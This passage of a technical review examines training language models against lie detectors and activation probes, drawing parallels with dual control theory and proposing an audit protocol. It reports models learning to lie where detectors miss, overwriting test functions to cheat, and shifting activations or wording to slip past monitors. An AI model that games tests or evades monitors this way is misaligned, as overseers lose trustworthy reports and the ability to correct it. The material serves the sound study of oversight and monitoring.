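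Probes at different layers may have less in common than judges do. Wong and colleagues fitted probes at five layers on the same data and penalised only the score at layer 22. The activations drifted at that layer and somewhat at layer 18, but not at layer 9. The scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. A second probe at another layer might therefore be unaffected by the shift in activations. It would not protect against changes in the text, because probes fitted on the same examples are likely to miss the same cases.

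### When a lie detector labels the training data

Training can exploit a detector's errors even if the detector never reads the model being trained. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. They fitted a linear lie detector on 5% of the examples, using the activations of the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The detector then helped label most of the rest:

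| Answer | Value |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector missed | +2 |
| Truthful answer | +1 |
| Lie that the detector caught | −1 |

These values imitate raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector flags the answer for an expert to review. Cundy and Gleave converted the values into preferences between the two answers in each pair. DPO trained the model directly on these preferences. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model, a network that predicts from the text which answers would be preferred. The model being trained then wrote eight answers per question, and the reward model scored them. The detector was used only for labelling.

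With GRPO, how often the model lied depended sharply on the detector's sensitivity (TPR). The model lied in 8% of its answers when trained with labels from a detector that caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. The change came at about 70–75% sensitivity, below which deception rates exceeded 85%.

Random misses would not explain this. If the detector catches every kind of lie equally often, a lie has an average value of

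2 − 3 × TPR

which is higher than the truth's value of 1 only if the TPR is below one third. At a TPR of 57%, the average lie is worth 0.29, so honesty should win easily. The GRPO model's lies paid better because nearly all of them scored below the detector's threshold. Between a sensitivity of one third and about 70%, training favoured lying because some lies were much harder for the detector to catch than others. Repeating the experiment with a detector that misses the same share of lies at random would test this explanation directly.

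DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detector sensitivities. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, for example, the model lied in 15% of its answers. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between DPO and GRPO to exploration. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and reinforces the ones that earn more reward, whereas DPO trains on one fixed pair per question, so the model has little opportunity to learn which lies the detector misses. The original model already lied in 22% of its answers, so a DPO result just under 25% shows that training did not teach the model to evade the detector, but it does not show that training made the model more honest.

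The strength of the KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a sensitivity of about 70%, around 90% of the GRPO model's answers were undetected lies when the penalty was weak, while a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. At about 90% sensitivity, the penalty's strength mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave suggest that there were then too few missed lies for the reward model to learn what they had in common. With 58,500 training pairs, a detector with 95% sensitivity misses about 2,900 lies, while one with 57% sensitivity misses about 25,000.

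This suggests that no fixed sensitivity is safe, since a reward model that learns more from each example could learn from fewer misses which kinds of deception the detector fails to catch. When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the true values instead of the preferences, it generally led to more deception at the same sensitivity.

The detector read only the original model's activations, so it was fooled entirely by changes in the text. Training can therefore still steer a model towards answers that the probe already misclassifies, even when the probe reads a frozen copy.

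The detector still scored many of the deceptive models' lies well above truthful answers, but below the threshold used for labelling. Labels that record only whether an answer crossed the threshold give the model no reason to lower its score further once it is below. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies, but it would also have flagged more truthful answers.

The experiment used one dataset and didn't measure how useful the answers were. The detector's training examples came from the same source as the questions used to train the model, whereas a developer's detector would probably face less familiar material. Deception showed no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Detectors improved with model size, from an AUROC of 0.981 on the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. But Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples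 to learn what a detector misses, and their experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

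## Dual control and the cost of keeping a measurement informative

A developer who trains on a probe's score has to decide how heavily to penalise a bad score. A weak penalty may not change the behaviour, but a strong one may change what the score measures. Control engineers face a related dilemma, which the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described in 1960 and named dual control. When a controller has incomplete information about a system, it has to steer the system and gather information about it at the same time, and the input that steers best now is often not the one that yields the most information.

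### Three ways to act on an uncertain estimate

Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, illustrates the problem with a system that has a single unknown number, b:

next y = y + bu + e

Here y is the deviation from a target, u is the controller's input, and e is fresh noise, with variance 1 in the calculations below. The controller's estimate of b is b̂, and the variance P measures its uncertainty about b. Suppose y is 1 and b̂ is 0.5.

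**Certainty equivalence** means acting as though the estimate were correct. If b were exactly 0.5, an input of −2 would bring the expected deviation to zero, so the controller applies −2 regardless of P.

**Caution** takes P into account. The expected square of the next deviation is

(y + b̂u)² + Pu² + 1

The middle term is the price of not knowing b, and it grows with the square of the input. Minimising the whole expression gives the cautious rule:

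u = −b̂y/(b̂² + P)

The table compares the two rules. The formula for the last column comes from *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026), which shows that the variance falls from P to P/(1 + Pu²) after one measurement.

| P before the step | Rule | Input | Expected squared deviation | P after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
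| 0.25 | Certainty equivalence | −2 | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | Caution | −1 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Certainty equivalence | −2 | 9.00 | 0.22 |
| 2 | Caution | −0.22 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

Doing nothing would give an expected squared deviation of 2. At P = 2, certainty equivalence is therefore far worse than doing nothing, but it removes 89% of the uncertainty. Caution is slightly better than doing nothing but removes only 9% of the uncertainty.

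A cautious controller can get stuck this way, because its uncertainty keeps its inputs small and small inputs reveal little. The problem is worse if b changes over time, since uncertainty then grows between measurements. In this example a cautious step can never remove more than b̂²y², or 0.25, from P. If changes in b add more than that at every step while y and b̂ stay where they are, P grows without limit and the input shrinks toward zero. Engineers call this turn-off, and Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971) is a report about it. The lecture slides for DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) describe the same sequence of damped control followed by less information for the next estimate. In Åström's system the controller would eventually become active again, because noise would push y so far from its target that even the cautious rule would produce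 a noticeable input.

An estimate of b̂ = 0 is worse. An engineer who doesn't know in which direction the input pushes the system might naturally start there. The cautious rule then sets the input to zero however large the deviation is, so the controller never learns anything about b.

The controller can avoid the trap by experimenting deliberately. (Engineers call this probing, which is unrelated to activation probes.) Suppose b̂ is 0, P is 2, y is 1, and the controller has two steps left. An input of 0.3 raises the expected squared deviation after the first step by 0.18. But the controller learns something about b from the result, and the cautious rule can use that to lower the expected squared deviation after the second step by 0.31. An input of −0.3 would work equally well, because the input's only purpose is to learn about b. If only one step were left, experimenting would raise the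 expected squared deviation with no later benefit. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) makes the point for a similar system that a controller that looks only one step ahead never experiments.

A controller sometimes gains nothing by experimenting. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts a theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if the inputs don't affect how accurate later estimates will be. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in Bar-Shalom and Tse's proof of the converse, and a counterexample to it. Wang and colleagues show how the converse can fail at a single step, when an input affects what the controller learns but the expected future cost is the same whatever the input.

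### Why engineers rarely compute the best rule

The ideal controller weighs the loss at the present step against the value of information at every later step. Finding it requires solving the Bellman equation, which sets the minimum expected total loss from any state equal to the lowest achievable sum of the present loss and the expected total loss from the next state. The state has to include the controller's probability distribution over the unknowns, because later inputs depend on it.

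For Åström's system, that takes three numbers, y, b̂ and P. Åström and Helmersson solved the equation numerically in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986). Their rule is close to the cautious one when the deviation is large. When the deviation is moderate and the estimate is poor, it gives larger inputs than either simple rule. Åström simulated it on a system whose b varied by a factor of ten and changed sign halfway through. The controller handled this with little difficulty, alternating between cautious inputs and experiments as b passed through zero.

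The difficulty grows quickly with the number of unknowns. With ten unknown parameters, a normally distributed belief has 10 means and 55 variances and covariances. A table with ten values for each of these 65 numbers would need 10⁶⁵ entries. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, wrote that even storing the solution was a major difficulty and that nobody had solved a realistic problem this way. Faster computers don't help much with a table this large. Wang and colleagues note that the equation generally has no closed-form solution even for one unknown parameter.

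One exception is *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026), which gives an explicit solution for linear systems with one input by planning for the worst disturbances and parameters instead of average ones. Its controller adds a random term to its input while it has too little data, then switches to certainty equivalence. Most practical designs are approximations. Wittenmark describes one that starts from a cautious controller and adds to its objective a term that depends on both the next input and the quality of the estimates, to encourage experimentation.

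### Good control with the wrong parameters

A controller can also do its job perfectly without learning the truth about its system. Suppose a system follows

y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) + 0.5u(t) + e(t+1) − 0.3e(t)

where the last term means that part of each shock carries over to the next step. The best possible rule is u = −1.2y, which leaves only the fresh noise e in the output.

A self-tuning regulator, which re-estimates its model as it runs, can find this rule with a model that is wrong in every respect. Åström's version assumes

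y(t+1) = θy(t) + u(t)

and applies u = −θy. This model doubles the effect of the input and ignores the carry-over of shocks. But if the least-squares estimate of θ settles, it settles where successive outputs are uncorrelated, and θ = 1.2 achieves that. Åström and Wittenmark, in *On Self-Tuning Regulators* (1973), prove a general version for regulators whose estimates converge.

Good control is therefore poor evidence that the regulator's model is accurate. An engineer who took this regulator's model as a description of the system would overestimate the effect of the input by a factor of two. Similarly, in the Countdown experiment of Fel and colleagues, training on an attached score made the model behave honestly but left the original probe nearly useless. The comparison is limited because a self-tuning regulator measures the output it controls, so an engineer can confirm from the records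 that the output is fine. In Countdown, confirming that the model behaved honestly required a record of its behaviour that didn't depend on the probe.

### How much variation learning requires

In 1982, Tze Leung Lai and Ching-Zong Wei worked out how much variation least squares needs when a controller chooses each input on the basis of earlier data. In a system where the next y depends on the current y and u, the two may vary a great deal in one combination and hardly at all in another. Let λ_max be the total variation accumulated in the combination that varies most, and λ_min the total in the one that varies least. (They are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the summed products of y and u.) Under mild assumptions about the noise, the estimates converge to the true values if

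λ_min → ∞ and log(λ_max)/λ_min → 0

If the controller always sets u = −0.8y, then u + 0.8y is always zero, so λ_min never grows and the condition fails. The same lack of excitation made two different systems produce identical records earlier.

The condition allows experiments to become rarer or smaller over time. Suppose the controller adds independent random noise to its input, with variance 1/√t at step t. After T steps the added variation totals about 2√T, while λ_max grows in proportion to T. Leaving out constants, the ratio in the condition is log(T)/(2√T). It falls from 0.046 after 10,000 steps to 0.007 after a million and continues toward zero, so the estimates converge. If the variance shrank as 1/t, the added variation would grow only as fast as log(T), so the ratio would level off above zero and the condition would no longer guarantee convergence.

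The rate 1/√t also keeps regret low, where regret is the total extra loss compared with a controller that knew the system from the start. The noise adds loss in proportion to its variance, which sums to about √T over T steps. Estimation errors add loss in proportion to their square, because a small mistake near the best rule has a second-order effect. With this much noise, the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so the loss from it also sums to about √T. Adding more noise would reduce the loss from estimation errors but increase the loss from the noise itself, and adding less would do the reverse.

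For linear systems with quadratic costs, Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster proved in 2020 that no method can make regret over T steps grow more slowly than √T in general, and that certainty equivalence with added random noise achieves this rate. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) cites a related proof that requires initial estimates good enough for the controller to keep the system stable. The regret per step, √T/T, then approaches zero as T grows, so for such systems staying informed worsens average performance only slightly in the long run.

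### Weak and strong penalties on a probe's score

No comparable theorem exists for probes, but Wong and colleagues measured what happens when a monitor has more or less influence on training. In their coding environment, where passing the tests earns 3 points, they tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points and several alarm thresholds. They also compared a fixed penalty for flagged responses with one proportional to the monitor's score.

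The estimate of average rewards from the earlier comparison of monitors suggests how much strength is needed. The table below extends that estimate to other settings, using the same success rate for honest attempts and the general deception probe's flag rates from before training.

| Penalty | Cheating caught | False alarms | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
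| 1.5 | 51% | 9.6% | 2.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.8% | 3.11 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 88% | 39.7% | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 51% | 9.6% | 0.44 | 0.97 |

Honesty gets a higher reward than cheating only in the last row. With a penalty of 1.5, cheating would still get more than honesty under a perfect monitor, 2.00 to 1.55. Wong and colleagues likewise found that small or infrequent penalties did not reduce cheating at all. The model could accept the occasional penalty and still get more reward by cheating, so it had no need to evade the monitor.

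To compare all the set-ups, they divided the average size of the penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 updates. A higher ratio was associated with fewer runs that ended in cheating (r = −0.65) and with more of the representation drift described earlier (r = −0.24). The ratio accounts for 42% of the variance in cheating but only 6% of the variance in drift. A developer can therefore use it to predict fairly well whether a penalty is strong enough to suppress cheating, but not how much the penalty will damage the probe. Neither correlation isolates the effect of strength, because the set-ups also differed in their thresholds and in the form of the penalty.

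Cheating had not yet emerged in the first 20 updates, so nearly all the penalties counted in this measure must have been for false alarms. This may partly explain why strong penalties cause drift. Before the model starts cheating, it can gain reward by lowering the probe's scores on honest work. This explanation fits the run in which the probe lost recall even though the model never cheated.

### Dropping flagged responses

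A developer can drop the penalty and use the probe only as a filter, which Wong and colleagues call screening. They left flagged responses out of the group average and the reward-driven part of the update. With language-model judges, screening had no advantage over penalties. With a probe, it stopped the drift, but the model kept cheating in ways the probe missed.

Better detection alone wouldn't solve this. When Wong and colleagues screened responses with perfect labels, which removed every successful cheat, cheating still took over in four of ten runs. They count a response as cheating only if it overwrites the test function and fails to solve the problem. A response that overwrites the function but also solves the problem counts as correct and stays in training.

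Suppose one of four attempts is a cheat, one solves the problem but also overwrites the tests, and two are honest failures. Screening removes the cheat. The others earn 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. The update therefore makes overwriting the tests more common, and on a problem the model can't solve, overwriting them is cheating. Because screening removed the cheat, the update doesn't discourage it directly, as a penalty would have.

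Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold so that screening also removed borderline responses. They tested this in a medical environment where the model earns partial reward for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. A penalty based on a probe that caught 18% of such answers had no effect. They then lowered the threshold until the probe caught 75%, screened instead of penalising, and added easier questions. Wrongful agreement fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the partial reward, while accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. But at that threshold the probe also flagged 48% of acceptable answers in labelled tests, so training discarded a lot of good data. In the biography environment, the same approach reduced invented details by only 9 points, and screening was slightly worse than a penalty.

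### When the penalty dominates the reward

At the other extreme, a graded penalty of up to 6 points made four of ten runs degenerate. In these runs the model stopped solving problems and gave useless answers with low probe scores. Some were programs that returned their own input, and one printed "Hello, world!".

A graded penalty makes this more likely because it lowers the reward for almost every response. On a problem the model can't solve, an honest attempt with a probe score of 0.4 earns 0.5 for code that compiles and loses 2.4, for a total of −1.9. A one-line program with a score of 0.03 earns 0.5 and loses 0.18, for a total of 0.32. GRPO then reinforces the useless program. In the runs that collapsed when trained against a probe, drift averaged −0.62, compared with −0.24 for the ordinary penalty.

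Such collapses occurred in only 12 of the study's 670 runs, and two of those had other causes. They are also easy to notice, because the model stops working.

### How far the parallel goes

In both dual control and training on a probe, one setting determines how well the system behaves now and how much we can learn from later measurements. Penalising the probe's score as though it were the truth corresponds to certainty equivalence, and reducing the penalty when the probe is less trustworthy corresponds to caution. A penalty that stops all cheating also removes the examples that would show whether the probe can still detect it, just as a controller that holds a system steady removes the variation it would need to learn from.

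The engineering advice doesn't apply here, however. Larger inputs are more informative in Åström's example, so a controller should act more boldly to learn more, whereas stronger penalties tended to make the probe less informative in Wong and colleagues' experiments. A developer who uses weaker penalties keeps a better probe but may get a model that cheats. There is also no equivalent of turn-off, in which weak action leads to a loss of information.

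Dual control also assumes that the controller can see the result of its experiment. An illustrative calculation, not a published result, shows what happens if the developer sees only a probe's score. Suppose a penalty of size u changes average misalignment by bu and the probe's average error by du, so the score changes by (b + d)u. Suppose also that the developer's initial uncertainty about b and d has a variance of 1 for each and no correlation. With stronger penalties or more runs, the developer can estimate b + d as precisely as they like, but the variance of b never falls below 0.5. Only a measurement of misalignment that doesn't rely on the probe can reduce it further.

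Feldbaum's dilemma arises because the controller has a single system and must experiment on it while it is in use. Unlike most engineers, a developer can instead copy the model, train the copy with a strong penalty, measure the damage to the probe, and delete the copy. Each of Wong and colleagues' runs on a model with 4 billion parameters took 8 to 12 hours on one high-end processor, and a leading commercial model would need far more computing time. The copy's results may also not reliably predict the real run, since a new random seed was enough to bring drift back in their experiments.

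## Design conditions that could restore identifiability

After training on a probe, a developer who knows only the average score can't separate at least two unknowns, the share of bad responses and the probe's sensitivity to them, and collecting more scores doesn't help. Control engineers handle the equivalent problem by changing the experiment. Five changes might work for probes: labelling responses from the current model, varying the penalty at random, keeping some probes out of every decision, training a comparison model without the penalty, and recording exactly how the penalty entered each update. The case for carrying these over from control engineering is an inference rather than a proof, and no published experiment appears to combine all five.

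### Labelled rollouts from the current model

A developer can use rollouts that someone has labelled good or bad without consulting the probe, in place of an engineer's external signal. The developer can then measure the probe's average score on bad responses (g) and on good responses (f), which are needed to estimate the share of bad responses.

The rollouts have to come from the current model, because g is an average over the kinds of bad response that model writes. Most published checks use older text. Fel and colleagues ran the starting model's rollouts through the trained model to test the Countdown probe, and did the same with answers from a public dataset to test the harmfulness probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues had the starting model answer the prompts they used for fine-tuning. Refitted probes reached an AUROC of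 0.91–1.00 on those answers. Such tests can show whether the network has changed how it represents old text, but not whether a probe catches what the trained model has begun to write.

Old labels may be wrong for the new model. The forum post *Misalignment classifiers* points out that intentional misalignment is a relation between a text and the agent that produced it, since the same wrong answer can be one model's mistake and another's deliberate underperformance. If the starting model lied and the trained model merely reads the lie, the trained model isn't deceiving anyone, so a low score from a probe for deceptive intent may be correct.

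Wong and colleagues labeled the current model's rollouts. Their coding environment detects when a program overwrites the test function, so a run of 400 updates with 256 rollouts each automatically produces 102,400 labels. These labels also showed that their biography probe had low recall on the cheating that emerged.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. The paper separates this kind of deception from simpler kinds using a scale borrowed from research on animals. A stick insect deceives through the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes, and this is the kind of deception a detector should catch.

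Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to assess loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model described applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or training may have given it a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. To find out which, Smith and colleagues would put the model in closely related situations, change what it believes, and see whether its behaviour changes to match, so assigning a single label could take a small investigation.

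### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a developer has 40 rollouts known to be bad, and the probe flags 28 of them. The measured recall is 0.7, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/40) = 0.072 and a 95% margin of about 0.14. The true recall probably lies between 0.56 and 0.84, so a sample of this size is enough to distinguish it from 0.9 but not from 0.8.

Finding the 40 may be the expensive part:

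| Share of rollouts that are bad | Labels needed to find 40 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80 |
| 10% | 400 |
| 1% | 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 40,000 |

The better a penalty suppresses misbehaviour, the more it costs to check the probe.

Concentrating labels on flagged rollouts hardly reduces the number needed. Suppose 1% of rollouts are bad, and the probe catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. About 41% of flagged rollouts are bad, so the developer can find 28 bad ones by labeling about 70. But only 0.3% of unflagged rollouts are bad, so finding the 12 that the probe missed takes about 3,900 labels. A second detector could pick out suspicious cases among the unflagged rollouts, but bad rollouts that both detectors miss would go uncounted, making the probe's recall look too high.

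Small labelling errors also matter more when misbehaviour is rare. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of good rollouts as bad, 4,000 labels produce about 40 false cases alongside the 40 real ones. The probe rarely flags the false cases, so its measured recall drops from 0.7 to about 0.36. Checking all 80 cases again would take little work and remove most of this error.

The rollouts may not be independent either. Wong and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt. If 40 bad rollouts came from five prompts, eight from each, and the probe's hits and misses within a prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 40 rollouts would be only as informative as about nine independent ones. The margin of error would grow from 0.14 to 0.30.

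The same 4,000 labels measure the model's behaviour much more precisely than they measure the probe's recall. Forty bad rollouts give a rate of 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. If the labeller finds none, the true rate is probably below 0.075%. For prompts like those in the audit, the developer can learn how often the model misbehaves without using the probe. The probe's recall matters for responses that nobody labels, including most of those the model gives after release.

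### Bad examples produced on purpose

When natural examples run out, a developer can try to elicit bad responses. The forum post *Calibrating alignment evals* compares this to mutation testing, in which software engineers plant known faults in a program and count how many their tests detect. It notes that a 97% pass rate means different things for an evaluation that catches 60% of misalignment and one that catches 99%. If there are no false alarms, the true share of bad cases is 5% for the first and 3% for the second.

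Planted faults resemble an external signal, since the developer sets m without looking at the score. But they reveal the probe's sensitivity only to planted faults. Smith and colleagues doubt that existing methods produce genuine deception. A model told to play a deceptive character may only be writing fiction as instructed, and one trained to misbehave after a trigger phrase may have learned only a reflex. Some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so an answer that contradicts its earlier statements can still be honest. Fine-tuning a model to plant a fault also changes its activations, so the developer is no longer auditing the original network.

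Elicitation can also fail on the models where it is needed. Fel and colleagues tried to elicit harmful answers by starting each answer with a compliant opening. This raised average harmfulness from 0.25 to 0.55 on Mistral trained by DPO with a text-based judge, but only from 0.01 to 0.04 on Mistral trained with the score from a frozen copy. The method would therefore yield many harmful examples from the DPO model but almost none from the other.

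A failed test on elicited examples is more informative than a successful one. If a probe misses crude lies that it caught before training, it has lost sensitivity, but if it still catches them, it may miss the subtler lies that training has favoured.

### Switching the penalty at random

Al-Tawaha and colleagues add a random signal to the controller's command and use it as their instrument. Their error bound mainly requires that the signal is independent of the noise, that the controller reacts only to past outputs, and that the signal affects the input strongly enough. In their analysis, the statistical error is proportional to 1/√(λN), where λ is the strength of the instrument and N is the number of samples. An instrument a quarter as strong therefore needs about four times as much data for the same error.

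*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves a related result for predictions that influence their own outcomes, such as a bank's estimate of a borrower's risk. If a fixed formula calculates the estimate from the borrower's features, borrowers with the same features always receive the same estimate, so the data generally can't separate the effect of the features from the effect of the estimate. Adding some randomness to the estimates makes it possible to separate them.

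For probes, a developer could randomly choose which training runs include the penalty. With labelled rollouts from each run, the difference in misbehaviour rates between the two groups estimates the penalty's effect on behaviour, and the difference in the probe's recall estimates the penalty's effect on the probe.

Randomisation can't replace the labels. In the earlier Gaussian illustration, a penalty of 0.8 lowered the score by 1.6 and misalignment by 0.8, compared with a run without a penalty. The usual instrumental-variable estimate divides the first effect by the second and gives 2, but the score of any given response rises by only 1 for each unit of misalignment. The estimate is wrong because the penalty also changes the probe's average error.

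Randomising whole runs takes a lot of compute. Switching the penalty on and off between updates of a single run would take less, but the weights would carry the effects of earlier penalties into updates made without it. Penalising a random half of the prompts has a similar problem, because what the model learns on one prompt affects its answers to others. This spillover would probably make the penalty's effect look too small. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that predictions don't change the distribution of people's features, whereas training on a probe changes the responses the probe is then applied to.

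No study appears to have randomised a probe penalty in any of these ways. Wong and colleagues came closest, varying the penalty's size, threshold and form and training ten runs with each setting. They chose the settings in advance and did not adjust them in response to a run's scores, so comparing the settings is a fair experiment even without random assignment. Randomisation matters more when a developer would otherwise increase the penalty whenever the score rises, because the penalty would then depend on the probe's errors.

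Ten runs per setting still leave a lot of uncertainty. If cheating emerged in nine of ten runs without a penalty and in five of ten runs with a penalty, the difference would be 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 76.

### Probes that play no part in decisions

A reserved probe remains an open-loop measurement only if it is not used in the reward or in any decision about which model to keep, when to stop training or what to try next.

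*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, another forum post, gives a numerical argument for keeping a detector out of training and using it only to test finished models. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass the test. The developer picks ideas at random, tests each finished model and discards those that fail. Of all models, 9% are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass, so by Bayes' rule a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains on the test and misaligned models can easily learn to pass it, the chance falls back to about 10%. This last figure is a judgement about how training would behave.

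The post concedes that real developers don't pick ideas at random but use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. The measurements then steer training again, through the developer's choices instead of the gradient. Suppose that across ten finished runs, misalignment and the reserved probe's average error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The run with the lowest score will on average score 2.2 below the mean, of which 1.1 is lower misalignment and 1.1 is favourable error. The chosen run is better on average, but its score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. Stopping a run when its reserved score is lowest has a similar effect.

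*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, adds that successive attempts aren't independent. The same people devise the ideas, and runs often differ in only a few settings, so each failure is evidence that the other ideas are poor. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. If five models fail before one passes, the chance is 34%.

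According to the reply, reserving a test is also not always best, because training on it might produce enough extra aligned models to make up for the weaker test. In the post's example, suppose training on the test raised the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 50%. A model that passes would still have a 50% chance of being aligned if training also raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 36%. A developer would need other evidence of such a large gain, because the test could no longer provide it. Reserving the test has a drawback too, since only one model in 5.6 would pass on average.

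Fel and colleagues provide a small check on whether choosing checkpoints by their scores inflates those scores. They chose the least harmful checkpoints among those that kept most of their general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts. For Mistral trained with a frozen copy's score, harmfulness was 0.01 on both the selection prompts and new ones. But the share of safe prompts it answered fell from 80% to 67% on new prompts. The starting model's share also fell, from 98% to 91%, so the new prompts were harder and selection can explain only part of the drop. These measurements came from text, but choosing checkpoints by a probe carries the same risk.

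A reserved probe can serve as a final test only once. If the developer changes the training because of the result, the next model needs a new probe, preferably one fitted on different examples so that it doesn't share the first one's blind spots.

### A comparison run without the penalty

Probes can lose accuracy during training even if nobody trains on their scores. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning weakened frozen probes and that refitting them recovered most of the lost performance. The damage depended on the subject of the training; fine-tuning on privacy, for instance, did the most harm to probes for private information. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) measured drops of roughly 8–10 AUROC points after fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to refuse harmful requests.

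Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) trained a model with GRPO on a coding reward. A frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps.

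Without a comparison run, a developer could easily blame a penalty for accuracy that a probe lost to ordinary drift. If the probe's accuracy drops by 0.20 with the penalty and by 0.15 without it, the penalty accounts for only 0.05, assuming the two effects add up. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiment, the original probe kept its accuracy in the run without a harm penalty, so ordinary drift can't explain why it failed in the run with an attached score.

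A model trained with a penalty and one trained without it may end up writing very different text. In Countdown, the model trained without a penalty opened the forbidden file every time, while the penalised models almost never did. If the probe's recall differs between the models' own rollouts, the difference might reflect the kinds of misbehaviour in those rollouts rather than the condition of the probe.

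Two further controls help. Wong and colleagues trained a model in an environment without the loophole, so it could not cheat and needed no penalty. Fel and colleagues penalised a random direction in the activations, which puts similar pressure on the model without giving it information about cheating. Running one fixed set of labelled texts through all the models also shows how far their activations have drifted, regardless of what they now write.

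Developers may be able to correct ordinary drift without labels. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* did so by running the same text through the old and new networks and fitting a linear map, plus an offset, between their activations. This restored the probe's performance in all nine cases. Rotating the activations alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Such a map restores the probe's earlier outputs on familiar text, but can't enable it to recognise a new kind of misbehaviour.

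### A recorded penalty rule

The indirect method that Meroi and colleagues prefer works only if the engineer knows the controller. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues stress that their positive results depend on recording each prediction along with its outcome. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes identifying these effects from observational data as an important practical obstacle.

Ignoring the recorded predictions when fitting a new predictor adds error if the prediction rule later changes. Suppose each prediction shifts its own outcome by α times the prediction. If someone fits the new predictor to data collected under one rule and then uses it under another, its mean squared error grows by α²d², where d is the root-mean-square difference between the two rules' predictions. With α = 0.5 and d = 0.4, the extra error is 0.04.

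With a complete record, a developer could calculate a penalty's effect without training a second model. In the earlier reweighting example, training multiplied each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(η(cm − λs)). Weighting each labelled response from the trained model by exp(ηλs) cancels the penalty. With η = 1 and λ = 0.8, this changes average misalignment from 0.2 to 1.0, the value that the task reward alone would have produced.

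The calculation is sensitive to errors in the record. If the developer believes λ was 0.6, the answer is 0.8 instead of 1.0. It also uses labels inefficiently, because a few responses receive very large weights. With these numbers, 1,000 labelled responses carry as much information as about 280 unweighted ones. Reweighting can't recover a kind of response that no longer appears in the sample.

In a real run, the penalty applied may differ from the one in the settings file. Fel and colleagues set the Countdown penalty to 0.4, then multiplied it by the ratio of each group's task-reward spread to the initial spread, capped at 1. In a group with half the initial spread, the penalty was 0.2. Libon and colleagues updated their probes after every step, so 50 steps of training involved 50 versions of the probes.

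A usable log would therefore contain the following for every rollout:

- the raw score and the version of the probe,
- the threshold and the penalty after any rescaling,
- the rewards of the other rollouts in the group,
- whether the trainer dropped the rollout.

The log should also record every time someone looked at a score and changed a setting, since that decision is part of the feedback too. Even a perfect log doesn't show which responses were bad, so it can't replace independent labels.

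### A combined protocol

The following protocol combines the five conditions. It is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Before training, define the misbehaviour, choose a way to label it that doesn't use the probes, and measure each probe on labelled rollouts from the starting model.
2. Reserve at least one probe and keep its scores hidden until the end.
3. Assign runs at random to train with or without the penalty, fix the stopping point in advance, and log the penalty as it enters each update.
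4. Give every final model the same prompts and label its rollouts without knowing which run they came from or how the probes scored them.
5. Run one fixed set of labelled texts through all the models to measure drift.

Five runs in each of two groups, at 4,000 labels per run, require 40,000 labels. A coding environment can supply them automatically, but collecting that many for strategic deception may not be feasible.

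The results would support different conclusions:

| Misbehaviour, compared with unpenalised runs | Probe's recall on current bad rollouts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | As high as before training | The penalty improved behaviour and the probe still works on these prompts |
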